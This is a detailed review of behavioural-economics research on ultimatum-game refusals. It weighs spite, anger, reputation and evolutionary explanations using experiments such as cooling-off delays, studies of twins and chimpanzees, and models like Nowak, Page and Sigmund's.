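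Moral concern alone never leads to a refusal in the model. Refusing costs money, and if everyone refused what they themselves would offer, nobody would earn anything. But moral concern does make a spiteful person refuse more. If utility rises in proportion to money, and the person would not refuse their own offer, the threshold becomes

α / (1 − κ + 2α)

With an α of 0.5, the threshold is 25% of the pie when κ is zero and 33% when κ is 0.5. Moral concern raises the threshold because it reduces the weight on the responder's own money but not the weight on getting less than the proposer. If it reduced both equally, the threshold would not change, so the increase depends on how the researchers chose to combine the two motives. The increase is consistent with some evidence, including Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's finding that people who score higher on measures of morality set higher thresholds.

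The proof applies only to people with the motives in the formula. The model leaves out reciprocity, so its responders react to a low offer in the same way whether it comes from a greedy proposer or a roll of the dice. It also assumes that people don't mind being ahead, that they expect nobody to offer or demand more than half, and that they plan for both roles before learning which one they have. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe acknowledge that morality involves more than asking what would happen if everyone acted alike. Their result shows that self-interest and this kind of morality cannot produce refusals by themselves, but it can't show that real responders are spiteful rather than angry at unkind treatment, because the model doesn't include that anger.

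The model also predicts far too few refusals. The researchers estimated α, β and κ for 96 people from their choices in other games, then predicted their thresholds in the ultimatum game. The average predicted threshold was about 3% of the pie, compared with about 33% in a large Spanish experiment. The researchers treat the exercise as qualitative and note that the people in their data were unusually tolerant. In a simplified ultimatum game, 81% had accepted an 85 to 15 split.

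### Generous refusers and selfish refusers

In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) tested whether people who refuse unfair offers are fair themselves. They studied 754 adults representative of a Spanish city's population, and then 623 university students. Each person stated which offers out of 20 euros they would accept in an ultimatum game, and also divided 20 euros in a dictator game. The researchers paid one participant in ten.

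A purely selfish person would give nothing in the dictator game and accept any positive offer in the ultimatum game. Someone who gives nothing but refuses unequal offers must have another motive, and Brañas-Garza and colleagues treat this combination as an unmistakable sign of spite.

In the city sample, 45% of people refused every offer below half, compared with 19% of the students. When these refusers were dictators, who alone decide how to split the money, about 70% of those in the city and 72% of those among the students gave away half, while 17% and 15% gave nothing. People who gave half or nothing as dictators were more likely to refuse every offer below half than those who gave an amount in between.

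Offers came in steps of 2 euros, so anyone who insisted on half would refuse 8 euros, which would cost the proposer 12. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this requires an α of at least 2, which means a willingness to pay 67 cents to take a euro from someone who is ahead. Nearly half of a city's adults probably don't feel this way about everyone richer than they are, especially since most of them gave a stranger 10 euros in the same experiment. They more likely have a standard of fair division that they apply to themselves as well as to others. Refusing 8 euros also cost them only about 80 cents on average, because they had a one-in-ten chance of being paid.

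The strict refusers who gave nothing in the dictator game are more likely to have refused out of spite, but the evidence is not conclusive. Some people take everything when they can and still get angry when someone else does the same to them. The dictator game cannot identify these people, because nobody has provoked the dictator.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimate a similar division. One type, 38% of their sample, would give nothing as dictators but refuse some very low offers. Another type, 29%, would give away nearly 40% of the money as dictators and also refuse some offers. The rest would accept any offer. The generous type's estimated α is 0.13, with a standard error of 0.08. It may well be zero, so the evidence that generous refusers are spiteful, even in the model's sense, is weak.

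In *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017) separated people who refused unfair offers by whether they would also punish on someone else's behalf. In the study, 453 adults from the Tokyo suburbs played an ultimatum game and a game in which an observer could pay to reduce the earnings of a person who had treated a third player unfairly. Of the 263 people who refused at least one unfair ultimatum offer, 144 also paid to punish as observers and 119 did not. In seven other games that measured cooperation, trust and generosity, those who also punished as observers scored about a third of a standard deviation above the average, while those who did not scored about a third of a standard deviation below it.

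The 119 people whom Yamagishi and colleagues call spiteful gave up money only when the unfair offer was made to them, which is also how people would behave if they were protecting their own interests. The researchers themselves suggest that such refusals may deter others from imposing a lower status on the responder. If that is right, the "spiteful" refusers may come closest to following a policy of not rewarding exploitation, while the others are enforcing a general rule about how people should treat each other.

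The same study found that the left caudate nucleus, a brain region that helps process rewards, was slightly larger in the spiteful group. The researchers take this as a sign that these people enjoy making an unfair partner suffer. But the size of a brain region is poor evidence of what someone feels, and the differences were barely statistically significant.

### Do exceptional altruists refuse more?

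Some researchers call refusal "altruistic punishment", because a proposer who has lost money may treat the next person better. If altruism is the motive, exceptionally altruistic people should refuse more often. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues tested this in *Is costly punishment altruistic?* (2016) with 16 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger and 28 similar people who had not. Each responded to 24 offers of 20%, 30% or 45% of the money.

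The donors and the comparison group refused about equally often. After the researchers adjusted for education, the donors seemed, if anything, slightly less likely to refuse the worst offers. With only 16 donors, the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

Refusal was more closely related to everyday kindnesses, such as holding doors open or letting others go ahead in a queue. People who reported more of such acts refused 30% offers more often. Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to social norms. In a separate survey, people rated both everyday kindnesses and punishing unfairness as common and desirable, but donating a kidney to a stranger as much less so.

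Economists use "spite" for any refusal meant to make the proposer lose money. In everyday language, the word also suggests malice towards people who have done nothing to deserve it, which fits only a minority of refusers. About one in six of the strict refusers in Spain gave nothing as dictators, and even they may have been reacting to bad treatment.

### Telling the proposer off

If anger makes people refuse, they might refuse less often when they can express it without giving up money. Xiao and Houser tested this in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior* (2005) with pairs of students dividing 20 dollars. Sixty-two pairs played the ordinary game. In another 86 pairs, the responder could also write the proposer a note, which the experimenter delivered with the decision. The note could not change the offer, and each pair played only once.

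Responders refused 12 of 20 offers of 4 dollars or less in the ordinary game, but only 6 of 19 when they could write a note. Independent readers classified the notes from 15 of those 19 responders as negative. One responder who accepted 4 dollars wrote "Thanks For Nothing," and another wrote "You are lucky I'm broke!"

The drop from 60% to 32% is large, but it comes from 39 decisions. The reported p-value of 0.04 is from a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08.

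Xiao and Houser suggest several reasons why a note might replace a refusal. Writing it may relieve the responder's anger, or the criticism may itself be a satisfying punishment. A responder may also want to make clear that accepting the money does not mean accepting an inferior position. A 2023 prisoner's dilemma experiment, *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*, helps to choose between these explanations. People punished their partner less when they could tell the partner how they felt, but not when they could only express their feelings privately. Relief alone therefore seems not to be enough, and people seem to want the other person to know how they feel.

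Physical signs of anger have not predicted refusals well. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, the researchers recorded activity in the facial muscles used to frown and found that frowning did not predict refusal. Unfair offers made participants who preferred equal outcomes frown more, but only in the impunity game, where hardly anyone refused. In the ultimatum game, these participants were more likely to refuse when their brain activity suggested that an offer had violated their expectations.

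### Waiting ten minutes or a day

Anger usually fades, so refusals that depend on it should become less common if people have to wait. Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students in Maastricht play in pairs for 10 euros. Half of the responders answered the offer immediately and then filled in a questionnaire. The others saw the offer, then spent about ten minutes on the questionnaire before answering. Without the delay, responders accepted 16% of offers of 2 euros and none of the offers of 1 euro. With the delay, they accepted 75% and 66%. The questionnaire's topic, which was favorite colors, reasoning problems or social justice, made no difference.

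Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, found a much smaller effect after a much longer wait. In their online experiment with 1,250 participants, proposers offered either 5 or 2 euros out of 10. Responders answered at once, and only then learned that they could change their answer 24 hours later. Some participants played for cash, and others for lottery tickets with the same average value but a small chance of winning 500 euros.

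| Experiment | Refusals of 20% when answering at once | Refusals after waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Grimm and Mengel, 10 minutes | 84% | 25% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, 24 hours, cash | 42.6% | 39.4% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, 24 hours, lottery tickets | 27.7% | 20.5% |

Only the lottery group became significantly more willing to accept. In the cash group, refusals fell from 40 to 37 out of 94.

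The timing of the first decision could explain part of the gap between the two experiments. Grimm and Mengel's responders first decided after the wait, whereas those in Oechssler and colleagues' online experiment had already given an answer and could keep it. People like to be consistent, so the online experiment may underestimate how much anger fades.

But the ten-minute result probably exaggerates the effect of waiting. Only 42 people responded in each version, and only some of them received low offers. The refusal rate without a delay was also unusually high, at 84%. In most laboratory games, around half of responders refuse a fifth of the money, which leaves far less room for the rate to fall. Waiting probably makes some people accept, but the result doesn't show that most refusals disappear within minutes.

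### Deciding in seconds

Experiments on quick decisions give conflicting results. Hochman, Ayal and Ariely (2015), in *Fairness requires deliberation*, told 18 students to follow their gut feelings and answer within two seconds, and 33 others to take at least three seconds and consider all the information. The hurried students accepted 27% of offers of a fifth of the money, compared with 7% in the slower group. For offers of a tenth, the figures were 19% and 2%. If people refused on an angry impulse and reconsidered when given time, we would expect the hurried students to have accepted less often than the slower group.

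The payment rule provides another explanation. Hochman and colleagues told participants that the computer would pick one of the offers they had accepted and pay them that amount. Refusing a low offer removed it from the draw at no cost, so someone who wanted only money should have refused all but the best offers. The slower group may have had time to work this out.

Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014), in *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, found that the effect of time depends on how unfair the offer is. They made 204 students wait 1, 2, 8 or 15 seconds before answering each of 64 offers. With longer waits, students became less willing to accept 40% of the money. They tended to refuse 10% however long they waited. After the shortest wait, those who answered fastest were the most likely to refuse 10%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that people give someone who makes a mildly unfair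 offer the benefit of the doubt until they have had time to think. However, the combined effect of time and unfairness was small and significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.0285). Ferguson and colleagues also count eight earlier studies of timing and refusal, with mixed results.

A quick refusal could come from a settled rule or from anger. Anyone with a firm standard can easily judge an offer of 10%, while an offer of 30% or 40% may require thought.

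### Is refusal a lasting trait?

A disposition to refuse has to last, and people do seem to behave fairly consistently from one game to another. Peysakhovich and others (2014) found that people who cooperate in one game tend to cooperate in others, and called this the "cooperative phenotype". According to *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, the same work also found that people who punish unfairness in one game tend to punish it in others, but that this tendency is unrelated to how cooperative they are. *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology*, a 2023 study with larger stakes and live interaction, found the same two general tendencies.

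Other research also distinguishes refusing unfair offers from being kind. In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012), Toshio Yamagishi and others challenged strong reciprocity, the theory that people reward kindness and punish unkindness out of a single preference for fairness. The review *Punishment* (2019) cites their work as evidence against the assumption that punishers are also cooperators. It adds that in a public goods game, where people can contribute to a shared fund or leave the cost to others, those who contributed nothing punished as much as those who contributed.

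In the Tokyo study, people who refused unfair offers were on average no more or less cooperative than people who accepted them. That average combined two groups of refusers of similar size, one that behaved generously in other games and one that behaved selfishly. A person's tendency to refuse can therefore be stable without indicating how they treat other people.

The evidence is stronger for consistency between games than over months or years. In the online experiment, people playing for cash refused almost as often after a day, but the published totals don't show whether some people switched in each direction.

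### Can a policy rest on anger?

Anger can commit someone to refusing only while it lasts. That may be long enough when the proposer needs an immediate answer, but a proposer who controls the timing can wait for the anger to pass. Given how responders behaved in Grimm and Mengel's experiment, a proposer would have earned the most by offering 5 euros when responders answered at once and 1 euro when they answered ten minutes later. Proposers knew about the delay, and there was some sign that it led them to make very low offers more often. Grimm and Mengel compare this with public authorities announcing bad news on a Friday afternoon, when nobody can respond until Monday.

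In the online experiment with cash, offering 2 euros was less profitable on average than offering half, even after a day's wait. Right after the offer, a proposer could expect about 4.60 euros from offering 2 euros, compared with 4.93 from offering half. A day later, a proposer could expect 4.85 euros from the low offer, so waiting removed most of the gap. With lottery tickets, the low offer was more profitable both before and after the wait.

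Under the strategy method, people also plan to refuse unfair offers before they have anything to be angry about. Some may be predicting how angry they would feel, but they do not need to be angry when they decide. A policy of refusing unfair offers could therefore rest on a standard that people can state in advance, with anger making them more likely to enforce it. People who refuse only when they are angry have much less protection, because a proposer can make a low offer and wait for the anger to pass.

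## Could refusing have evolved as protection against exploitation?

A responder who refuses a low offer in anger gives up money, and our ancestors would have given up food or other things they needed. Natural selection should have favored people who took whatever they could get, unless a readiness to refuse brought some advantage. The economists Jack Hirshleifer (1987) and Robert Frank (1988) argued that this readiness is an advantage because people treat someone better when they expect that person to get angry.

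### Anger as a guarantee

In *Passions Within Reason*, Frank imagines a man with a $200 briefcase that someone wants to steal. Taking the thief to court would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings, so a thief who knows that the owner thinks only about money can safely steal it. But if the thief expects the owner to be furious enough to go to court anyway, the thief will leave the briefcase alone, and the owner will keep it without losing the $300.

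Hirshleifer argued that emotions can guarantee threats and promises that a calculating person would not carry out. In the ultimatum game, the threat is to refuse. According to *Predictably Angry* (van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues, 2014), this argument assumes that other people can tell in advance who will get angry, and that angry people are really willing to pay to harm whoever mistreated them. Imitation is also a problem, because if looking hot-tempered brings better offers, the people who gain most are those who look hot-tempered but accept every offer. As they become more common, proposers have less reason to take the look seriously.

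### A reputation for taking low offers

*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) models how a readiness to refuse could spread. It begins with a simplified game that allows only a high offer and a low one, such as 4 or 1 euros out of 10. Low-offer accepters offer 1 and accept anything, generous accepters offer 4 and accept anything, and fair refusers offer 4 and refuse 1. A fourth kind of player, who offers 1 and refuses 1, soon dies out.

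Each pair plays twice, once in each role. The table shows what the player on the left earns in total. The first number applies when proposers know nothing about responders. The second applies when proposers sometimes learn that a responder accepts low offers, so players who normally offer 4 offer that responder 3 on average.

| Player | Against a low-offer accepter | Against a generous accepter | Against a fair refuser |
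|---|---|---|---|
| Low-offer accepter | 10 → 10 | 13 → 12 | 4 → 3 |
| Generous accepter | 7 → 8 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 9 |
| Fair refuser | 6 → 7 | 10 → 11 | 10 → 10 |

In the model, a strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the population's average, either because its users have more children or because other people copy them. If everyone offers 4 and nobody knows anything about anyone else, nobody has to refuse, so fair refusers and generous accepters both earn 10, and their numbers drift up and down by chance. But whenever a few low-offer players appear, fair refusers earn 6 against them and generous accepters earn 7, so the refusers gradually disappear. Once refusers are rare, low offers earn more than fair ones, and eventually everyone offers 1 and accepts 1.

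With a little information, a generous accepter earns 9 against a fair refuser instead of 10, so accepting everything lowers a player's earnings even when no low-offer players are around. The population can settle on either low offers or fair ones, depending on its starting mix. If it contains only low-offer accepters and fair refusers, the fair refusers take over unless the low-offer accepters make up more than 70% at the start. With occasional random changes of strategy, fairness prevails in the long run.

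Nowak and colleagues then simulated the full game with 100 players, each with their own offer and threshold. In each generation, a player made about 50 offers and received about 50. A fraction of the population learned of each accepted deal. Proposers made their usual offer unless they knew the responder had accepted less, in which case they offered that smaller amount. Sometimes they tried a slightly lower offer to see whether the responder would take it. Players who earned more had more offspring, who inherited their parent's offer and threshold with small random changes. When nobody learned about past deals, offers and thresholds fell almost to zero. When enough players learned about them, offers rose to nearly half, with thresholds slightly below the offers.

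The equal split depends partly on the model's rule that players could not demand more as responders than they kept for themselves as proposers. Nowak and colleagues note that without this rule, well-informed proposers would eventually offer almost the whole sum, because responders would set their minimum first and proposers would have to meet it. Reputation can therefore explain why people refuse but not, by itself, why so many insist on half.

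### How often must the proposer know?

Whether a higher threshold pays depends on how often proposers know it. Suppose a responder who accepts any offer of at least 1 euro considers raising the threshold to 3. Proposers who don't know the threshold offer between 1 and 3 euros 10% of the time, and those offers average 2 euros, so refusing them costs the responder 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 euros per game with an uninformed proposer. Proposers who know the threshold offer exactly that amount, so the responder gets 3 euros from them instead of 1. Raising the threshold therefore pays if the responder's proposers know it in more than 1 in 11 games.

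If s is the chance that the proposer knows the threshold, raising it pays when

2s > 0.2 × (1 − s), which means s > 1/11, or about 9%

The higher threshold therefore earns more even if more than nine out of ten proposers know nothing about it. But this result depends on low offers being rare. If uninformed proposers made them half the time, refusing would cost an average of 1 euro per game with such a proposer, and more than a third of proposers would have to know about the threshold for it to earn more. Refusal is therefore harder to start among people who usually make low offers than to sustain among people who usually make good ones.

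The calculation also assumes that informed proposers always match the responder's threshold. If they match it only half the time and otherwise make an offer that the responder refuses, the responder gets 1.50 euros on average from an informed proposer instead of 1 euro. With low offers at 10% again, observability would have to exceed 29%.

In Akdeniz and van Veelen's version of Nowak and colleagues' model, proposers' willingness to meet a responder's threshold, the lowest offer the responder will accept, also evolves. Each player has a threshold, a default offer for responders whose thresholds they don't know, and a maximum they will offer to meet a threshold they do know. As thresholds become easier to observe, the average threshold rises. Offers to unknown responders rise too, because any of them might refuse. A modest advantage for individuals who refuse low offers can therefore lead to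 better offers for everyone, including people who would have accepted less.

When proposers always know the threshold, the responder in effect makes the final demand, and the proposer does best to accept it. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt that thresholds above half would evolve in reality, because the rules of the game make it easier for the proposer to commit than for the responder. They also point out that the visibility of thresholds should itself evolve. Proposers want to know every responder's threshold, and responders with high thresholds want to reveal them, but those with low thresholds would rather keep them secret.

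### Could refusal survive without any benefit?

Two other well-known models leave out reputation. John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson published one in 1995, and Rand, Tarnita and colleagues published the other in 2013, in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*. In both, refusing never benefits the refuser, but new refusers keep appearing through mutation, experimentation or error.

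These models depend on proposers' mistakes costing more than responders' mistakes. A responder who refuses 1 euro out of 10 loses 1 euro, while a proposer who offers 1 euro when the responder would have accepted 2 loses the 8 euros they could have kept. Selection therefore removes stingy proposers faster than it removes refusers. While some refusers remain, proposers do well to offer a little more than most responders require, and these better offers make it less costly for responders to have a high threshold.

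Akdeniz and van Veelen accept this reasoning but argue that it isn't what produces high offers and thresholds in the two models. Those come mainly from the way the models introduce mutants. In Gale, Binmore and Samuelson's model, the share x of proposers who make a particular offer changes at the rate

(1 − δ) × (that offer's payoff − average payoff) × x + δ × (1/n − x)

Here δ (delta) is the mutation rate and n is the number of possible offers. The first part describes selection. The second describes mutation, which pushes every offer towards the same share of the population, 1/n, regardless of its payoff. If every offer from nothing to the whole pie were equally common, the average would be half the pie. Mutation therefore pulls the average offer up towards half while selection pulls it down, and the same applies to thresholds. In Rand and colleagues' simulations, a mutant gets a new offer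 and threshold drawn at random from the whole range, so the average mutant offers half and demands half.

When Akdeniz and van Veelen limited mutations to small steps up or down from the parent's value, both offers and thresholds fell. They could still raise the averages to levels seen in experiments by weakening selection in Rand and colleagues' model. But that proves little, because with no selection the averages drift to half of the amount being split.

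Weak selection also makes other wrong predictions. At any one time, nearly everyone in a simulated population has the same threshold, and that threshold moves across almost the whole range over the generations. In real populations, thresholds differ a lot between individuals and less between societies. In the simulations, the average offer is below the average threshold almost as often as above it, whereas real proposers tend to offer more where the people around them refuse more.

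The second objection is that both models predict the wrong distribution of thresholds, in which zero is the most common. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that a successful evolutionary model must include a way for refusers to benefit. But their result does not show that the benefit is better offers. Refusers could also gain by harming their competitors.

### Refusing as a way to harm rivals

Natural selection depends on how well individuals do compared with others. Refusing an offer of 1 euro out of 10 costs the responder 1 euro and the proposer 9, so it can improve the responder's relative position if the proposer is a competitor. In *The evolution of fairness through spite*, Forber and Smead (2014) studied when this relative gain is enough for refusal to spread.

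The researchers used a game in which players offer either half or a smaller share, which was a tenth in most of their simulations. It has the same three types as before, plus a spiteful type who makes low offers and also refuses them. With probability r, players meet someone of a different type, and otherwise they meet anyone at random. This arrangement, which the researchers call negative assortment, helps spiteful players because the losses they cause fall mostly on other types. Spiteful players can invade a population of low-offer accepters when r is greater than the cost of refusing divided by the harm it does. Refusing 1 euro out of 10 costs the responder 1 euro and the proposer 9, so r must be greater than 1/9, or about 11%.

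The table shows where 10,000 simulated populations ended up at each level of r.

| r | Only low-offer accepters | Fair refusers and generous accepters | Spiteful players and generous accepters | Average share of fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 27% | 14% | 34% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 24% | 76% | 44% |

Spite makes fair offers more common because it does little harm to those who make them. A responder who refuses an equal split loses as much as the proposer, so even spiteful players accept one. With occasional mutations, populations of fair refusers and generous accepters are no longer stable, and only the mixture with spiteful players preserves many fair offers. Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, also found that spite helps fairness evolve and altruism hinders it.

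Small groups create some negative assortment automatically, because players never meet themselves. In a group of N, r is 1/(N − 1), and Forber and Smead's condition then implies that selection favors refusing only when the offer is less than 1/N of the pie. Nowak and colleagues cite the same limit from earlier work. In a group of ten, selection would favor refusing offers of less than 1 euro out of 10, but not offers of 2 or 3. To explain ordinary refusals, the spite account needs a stronger reason for unlike types to meet, such as frequent dealings with outsiders.

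Researchers have since modeled other conditions that favor spite. In *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025), players meet at random, but prejudiced players offer more to one another and demand less. When the low offer is 10% of the pie and the high one is 50%, spite jumps once these adjustments reach 20 percentage points. At that level, two prejudiced and spiteful players can make a deal at 30%, because one raises the offer from 10% and the other lowers the demand from 50%. They can then profit from each other while still refusing low offers from outsiders.

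In *Stochastic ultimatum game*, Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026) model pairs who bargain repeatedly over a renewable resource, such as a fishery, that one of them owns. A deal depletes the resource, and a refusal lets it recover. If the resource grows back slowly, spite dominates while it is scarce. The resulting refusals restore the resource, and fair offers become common again. In this model, refusing also helps by letting the resource recover, which would be a benefit even if nobody were trying to exploit anyone.

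In Forber and Smead's mixture, everyone who refuses low offers also makes them, and everyone who makes fair offers accepts anything. Earlier experiments can test whether people follow this pattern. In Spain, most of the strict refusers whom Brañas-Garza and colleagues studied gave away half as dictators. Dictator giving differs from an ultimatum offer, but it is hard to see why spiteful people would give more when nobody could refuse. This kind of spite may explain the minority who kept everything, but most refusers look more like Nowak and colleagues' fair refusers.

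### Can strangers recognize someone who will refuse?

The commitment argument works only if proposers have some idea of who will refuse. Friends and neighbors can learn this from experience. To test whether strangers can see it in someone's face, van Leeuwen and colleagues photographed and filmed 131 responders in Tilburg before telling them about the game. Each proposer then offered a responder either 2 or 5 euros out of 9. Of the 69 responders offered 2 euros, 20 refused. Observers in Amsterdam later saw pairs of these responders, one who had refused and one who had accepted, and earned money for picking out the refuser.

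Observers who saw photographs were right 54.8% of the time, significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Those who watched silent video clips were right 51.7% of the time, which could easily be chance. The published version, *Predictably angry* (2018), reports that observers did 10% better than random guessing, or about 55% correct.

The observers did better with refusers who seemed likely to get very angry, recognizing them in 61% of the photograph pairs. But there were only seven such refusers, and the researchers had to estimate most responders' anger from facial features, mainly asymmetry. Software had measured the immediate reactions of only 25 people who received low offers, and among them refusers were not significantly angrier than accepters (p = 0.17).

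Always choosing the more asymmetrical face would have identified the refuser in 69% of pairs. Asymmetry is hard to fake, so it could be a more reliable sign than an angry expression. The researchers found this rule in the same data they used to test it, although a pilot study with 28 responders showed a similar difference in refusal rates.

A sign this weak may not be worth acting on. In this experiment, a proposer could offer 2 euros and keep 7 if the responder accepted, or make a higher offer and keep 4 for certain. A proposer who cares only about money should therefore offer 2 euros unless the chance of refusal is above 43%. Overall, 29% of responders refused. If a proposer could judge a single face correctly 55% of the time, someone who looked like a refuser would have a 33% chance of refusing and someone who didn't would have a 25% chance, so the proposer should offer 2 euros to both.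 With 69% accuracy, the first figure would be 48%, and the proposer would earn more on average by making the higher offer to people who looked like refusers. Proposers who can offer any amount might respond to a weaker sign by offering slightly more.

Other experiments suggest that proposers respond to faces, but not always to the features that predict what a responder will accept. PsyPost's *angry faces back up verbal threats making them seem more credible* describes an online experiment in which 870 people saw a video and a written demand before offering a share of 1 dollar. Van Leeuwen and colleagues report that large demands got better offers when the person in the video looked angry. She was an actor who made no real decisions, so the experiment shows that looking angry can raise offers whether or not the anger is genuine. In another experiment they describe, proposers offered more to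 responders with trustworthy faces, although these responders did not have higher thresholds for accepting. People with dominant faces had lower thresholds, but proposers did not take advantage of this.

So far, the evidence that people can tell at first sight who would refuse a low offer is too weak to support the commitment argument. Proposers more plausibly find out through reputation among people who know one another, which is what Nowak and colleagues modeled. Experiments with strangers cannot measure the effect of such reputation.

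### Do chimpanzees refuse?

Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello (2007) had pairs of chimpanzees divide raisins. One chimpanzee chose one of two trays and pulled it halfway. The other could pull it the rest of the way, which gave both food, or leave it. The choices were the same as in Falk and colleagues' experiment with people, who judged an 8/2 offer by what else the proposer could have offered. The chimpanzees accepted almost any offer that gave them something, whatever the alternative had been.

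Darby Proctor and colleagues (2013) had chimpanzees choose between tokens that stood for an equal or an unequal division of food. The chimpanzees chose the equal division more often when they needed their partner's cooperation to get the food, but no responder refused an offer here either. Live Science's *Fairness May Have Roots in Spite, Study Finds* mentions chimpanzees as another species that values fairness in the ultimatum game. Proctor's results may support this for proposers, but neither experiment shows chimpanzees giving up food to punish an unfair offer.

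Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys have sometimes refused to take part in tasks when a partner got a better reward. But the experimenter set the rewards, and a refusal took nothing from the partner, so these tasks were closer to the impunity game than to the ultimatum game.

If chimpanzees do not refuse low offers, the human tendency probably evolved after our ancestors split from theirs, or people learn it. Either would fit the commitment account. Humans rely more on agreements about sharing, and they can tell third parties how someone behaved, so a reputation for refusing would be more useful to them than to chimpanzees. But this explanation came after the results. If chimpanzees had refused, supporters of the account could have said that the tendency evolved before the split.

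### What the Swedish twins show

Björn Wallace and colleagues (2007) played the ultimatum game for money with twins from the Swedish Twin Registry. They estimated that genetic differences account for more than 40% of the variation in people's willingness to refuse. *Genetics and Ultimatum Game* (2007) reports that identical twins' acceptance thresholds were significantly correlated and fraternal twins' were not. We would expect a weaker correlation between fraternal twins if genes matter, since they share only about half of the genes that vary between people. If genes explained 40% of the variation and upbringing none, the correlations would be about 0.4 for identical twins and 0.2 for fraternal ones.

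This is good evidence that people differ in how readily they refuse partly because of their genes, but not that refusing was ever an advantage. *The Ultimatum Game* (2007) quotes the researchers' own warning that heritability gives no direct evidence of the evolutionary process behind a behavior. Heritability measures how much of the difference between people comes from genes, so a trait can evolve because it is useful and still have low heritability. For example, nearly everyone inherits five fingers on each hand, and much of the variation in finger number comes from accidents.

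Persistent genetic differences could mean that high and low thresholds have done about equally well, or that the threshold made little difference to survival. The best threshold may also have depended on what other people did. The twin study doesn't show which of these is right. Its estimate of the effect of shared upbringing was very small, but it covers only differences within Sweden. If all Swedish children learned the same standard of fairness, comparing Swedish twins would not reveal it.

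### Old feelings in a new situation

Refusing an anonymous offer in a single game brings the responder no later benefit. According to the mismatch hypothesis, people refuse anyway because their feelings evolved when our ancestors mostly dealt with people they would meet again. Someone who refused a bad share could then hope for a better one next time.

Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, modeled a history in which the same two players meet repeatedly and each responds only to the other's last move. When the game is likely to be short, fairness is stable if both players copy their partner's last move. When the game is likely to be longer, fairness is stable if proposers copy and responders always insist on a high offer. In a single game, low offers and low demands are stable and fair ones are not.

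Fehr and Henrich emphasize that many people punish unfairness even in anonymous encounters with strangers they won't meet again. The hypothesis is an attempt to explain this behavior, so the behavior doesn't refute it. Evidence that people adjust to the situation is more of a problem. In Abbink and colleagues' experiment, visible refusals became less common towards the end, when responders had less to gain from teaching proposers to make fairer offers. People evidently notice when refusing has become less useful, though they may not adjust fully.

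In another version of the hypothesis, people evolved a dislike of inequality for use in other games and bring it with them to this one. Akdeniz and van Veelen object that most models of those other games are prisoner's dilemmas, in which altruism or perhaps spite evolves, but not a dislike of inequality. They also argue that a general dislike of inequality can't explain why people refuse less often when a computer made the offer or when the proposer had no better alternative.

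A preference for reciprocity fits this evidence better. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, modeled people who play both ultimatum and dictator games and must have the same social preferences in both. When evolution depended only on material success, people developed a strong preference for reciprocity and little concern for equality as such. This suggests that a single emotional response could be profitable across a range of situations even if it leads to losses in some.

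The commitment and mismatch accounts therefore overlap. Frank's argument also needs people to keep refusing in situations where it does them no good, such as an anonymous laboratory. The two accounts differ about what made refusing worthwhile in the past. In the mismatch account, people dealt with the same partner repeatedly, and a refusal improved that partner's next offer. In the commitment account, a reputation for refusing improved offers from everyone who knew about it, including people who had never had an offer refused.

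### Could people have learned it?

In these models, refusing can spread without genetic inheritance. Nowak and colleagues note that their results apply equally to people who learn by trial and error or imitate those who do well, and Gale, Binmore and Samuelson's model is explicitly about learning. If people see that neighbors who refuse bad deals get better ones, they may start refusing too, and a community could develop a habit of refusing within a generation or two.

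*Gene–culture interaction and the evolution of the human sense of fairness* cites many studies in which culture and social learning are important in forming people's ideas of fairness. Learning would also explain the large differences between societies more easily than genes alone would. People may inherit a tendency to get angry at unfair treatment and learn from those around them what counts as unfair. This would fit both the Swedish results and the very different thresholds found elsewhere.

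Refusing could be a learned habit and still protect people from exploitation. But people might also refuse because it is the local custom, whether or not it benefits anyone. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know whether people copy refusers because refusers do well or because most people refuse.

### What would count against an evolved policy?

The commitment account has passed two tests. The most common minimum acceptable offer is above zero, and people react more strongly to deliberate unfairness than to bad luck. But these results also fit other accounts in which people benefit from reciprocity, so they only partly support the commitment account.

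A more direct test would measure people's thresholds in private, then have both strangers and people who know them well make them offers. If the commitment account is right, those who know them well should offer more to people with high thresholds, even if they care only about their own earnings. If they offer the same to everyone, or offer less than the threshold and lose the deal, refusers are not getting the benefit that the account depends on. Researchers would also need to measure the thresholds again after a year or more, because a threshold that changes from month to month would be of little use as a reputation.

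Group size could help show whether people refuse out of spite or to protect themselves. If they refuse to get ahead of rivals, they should refuse more often when they compete directly with the proposer, and much less often as the group grows. If they refuse to protect themselves, their refusals should depend more on whether future proposers will find out.

Evidence from small societies fits poorly with a purely genetic version of the account. People in small communities know a lot about one another, so a reputation for refusing should be especially useful there. Yet in several of the small societies that Henrich and others studied, responders hardly ever refused, while Americans were among the most demanding. This may be because the games were anonymous, or because members of close communities have easier ways to deal with greedy people, such as gossip or avoidance. But if refusers in these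 communities were treated no better than other people in everyday life, it would be hard to maintain that refusing evolved as protection against exploitation.

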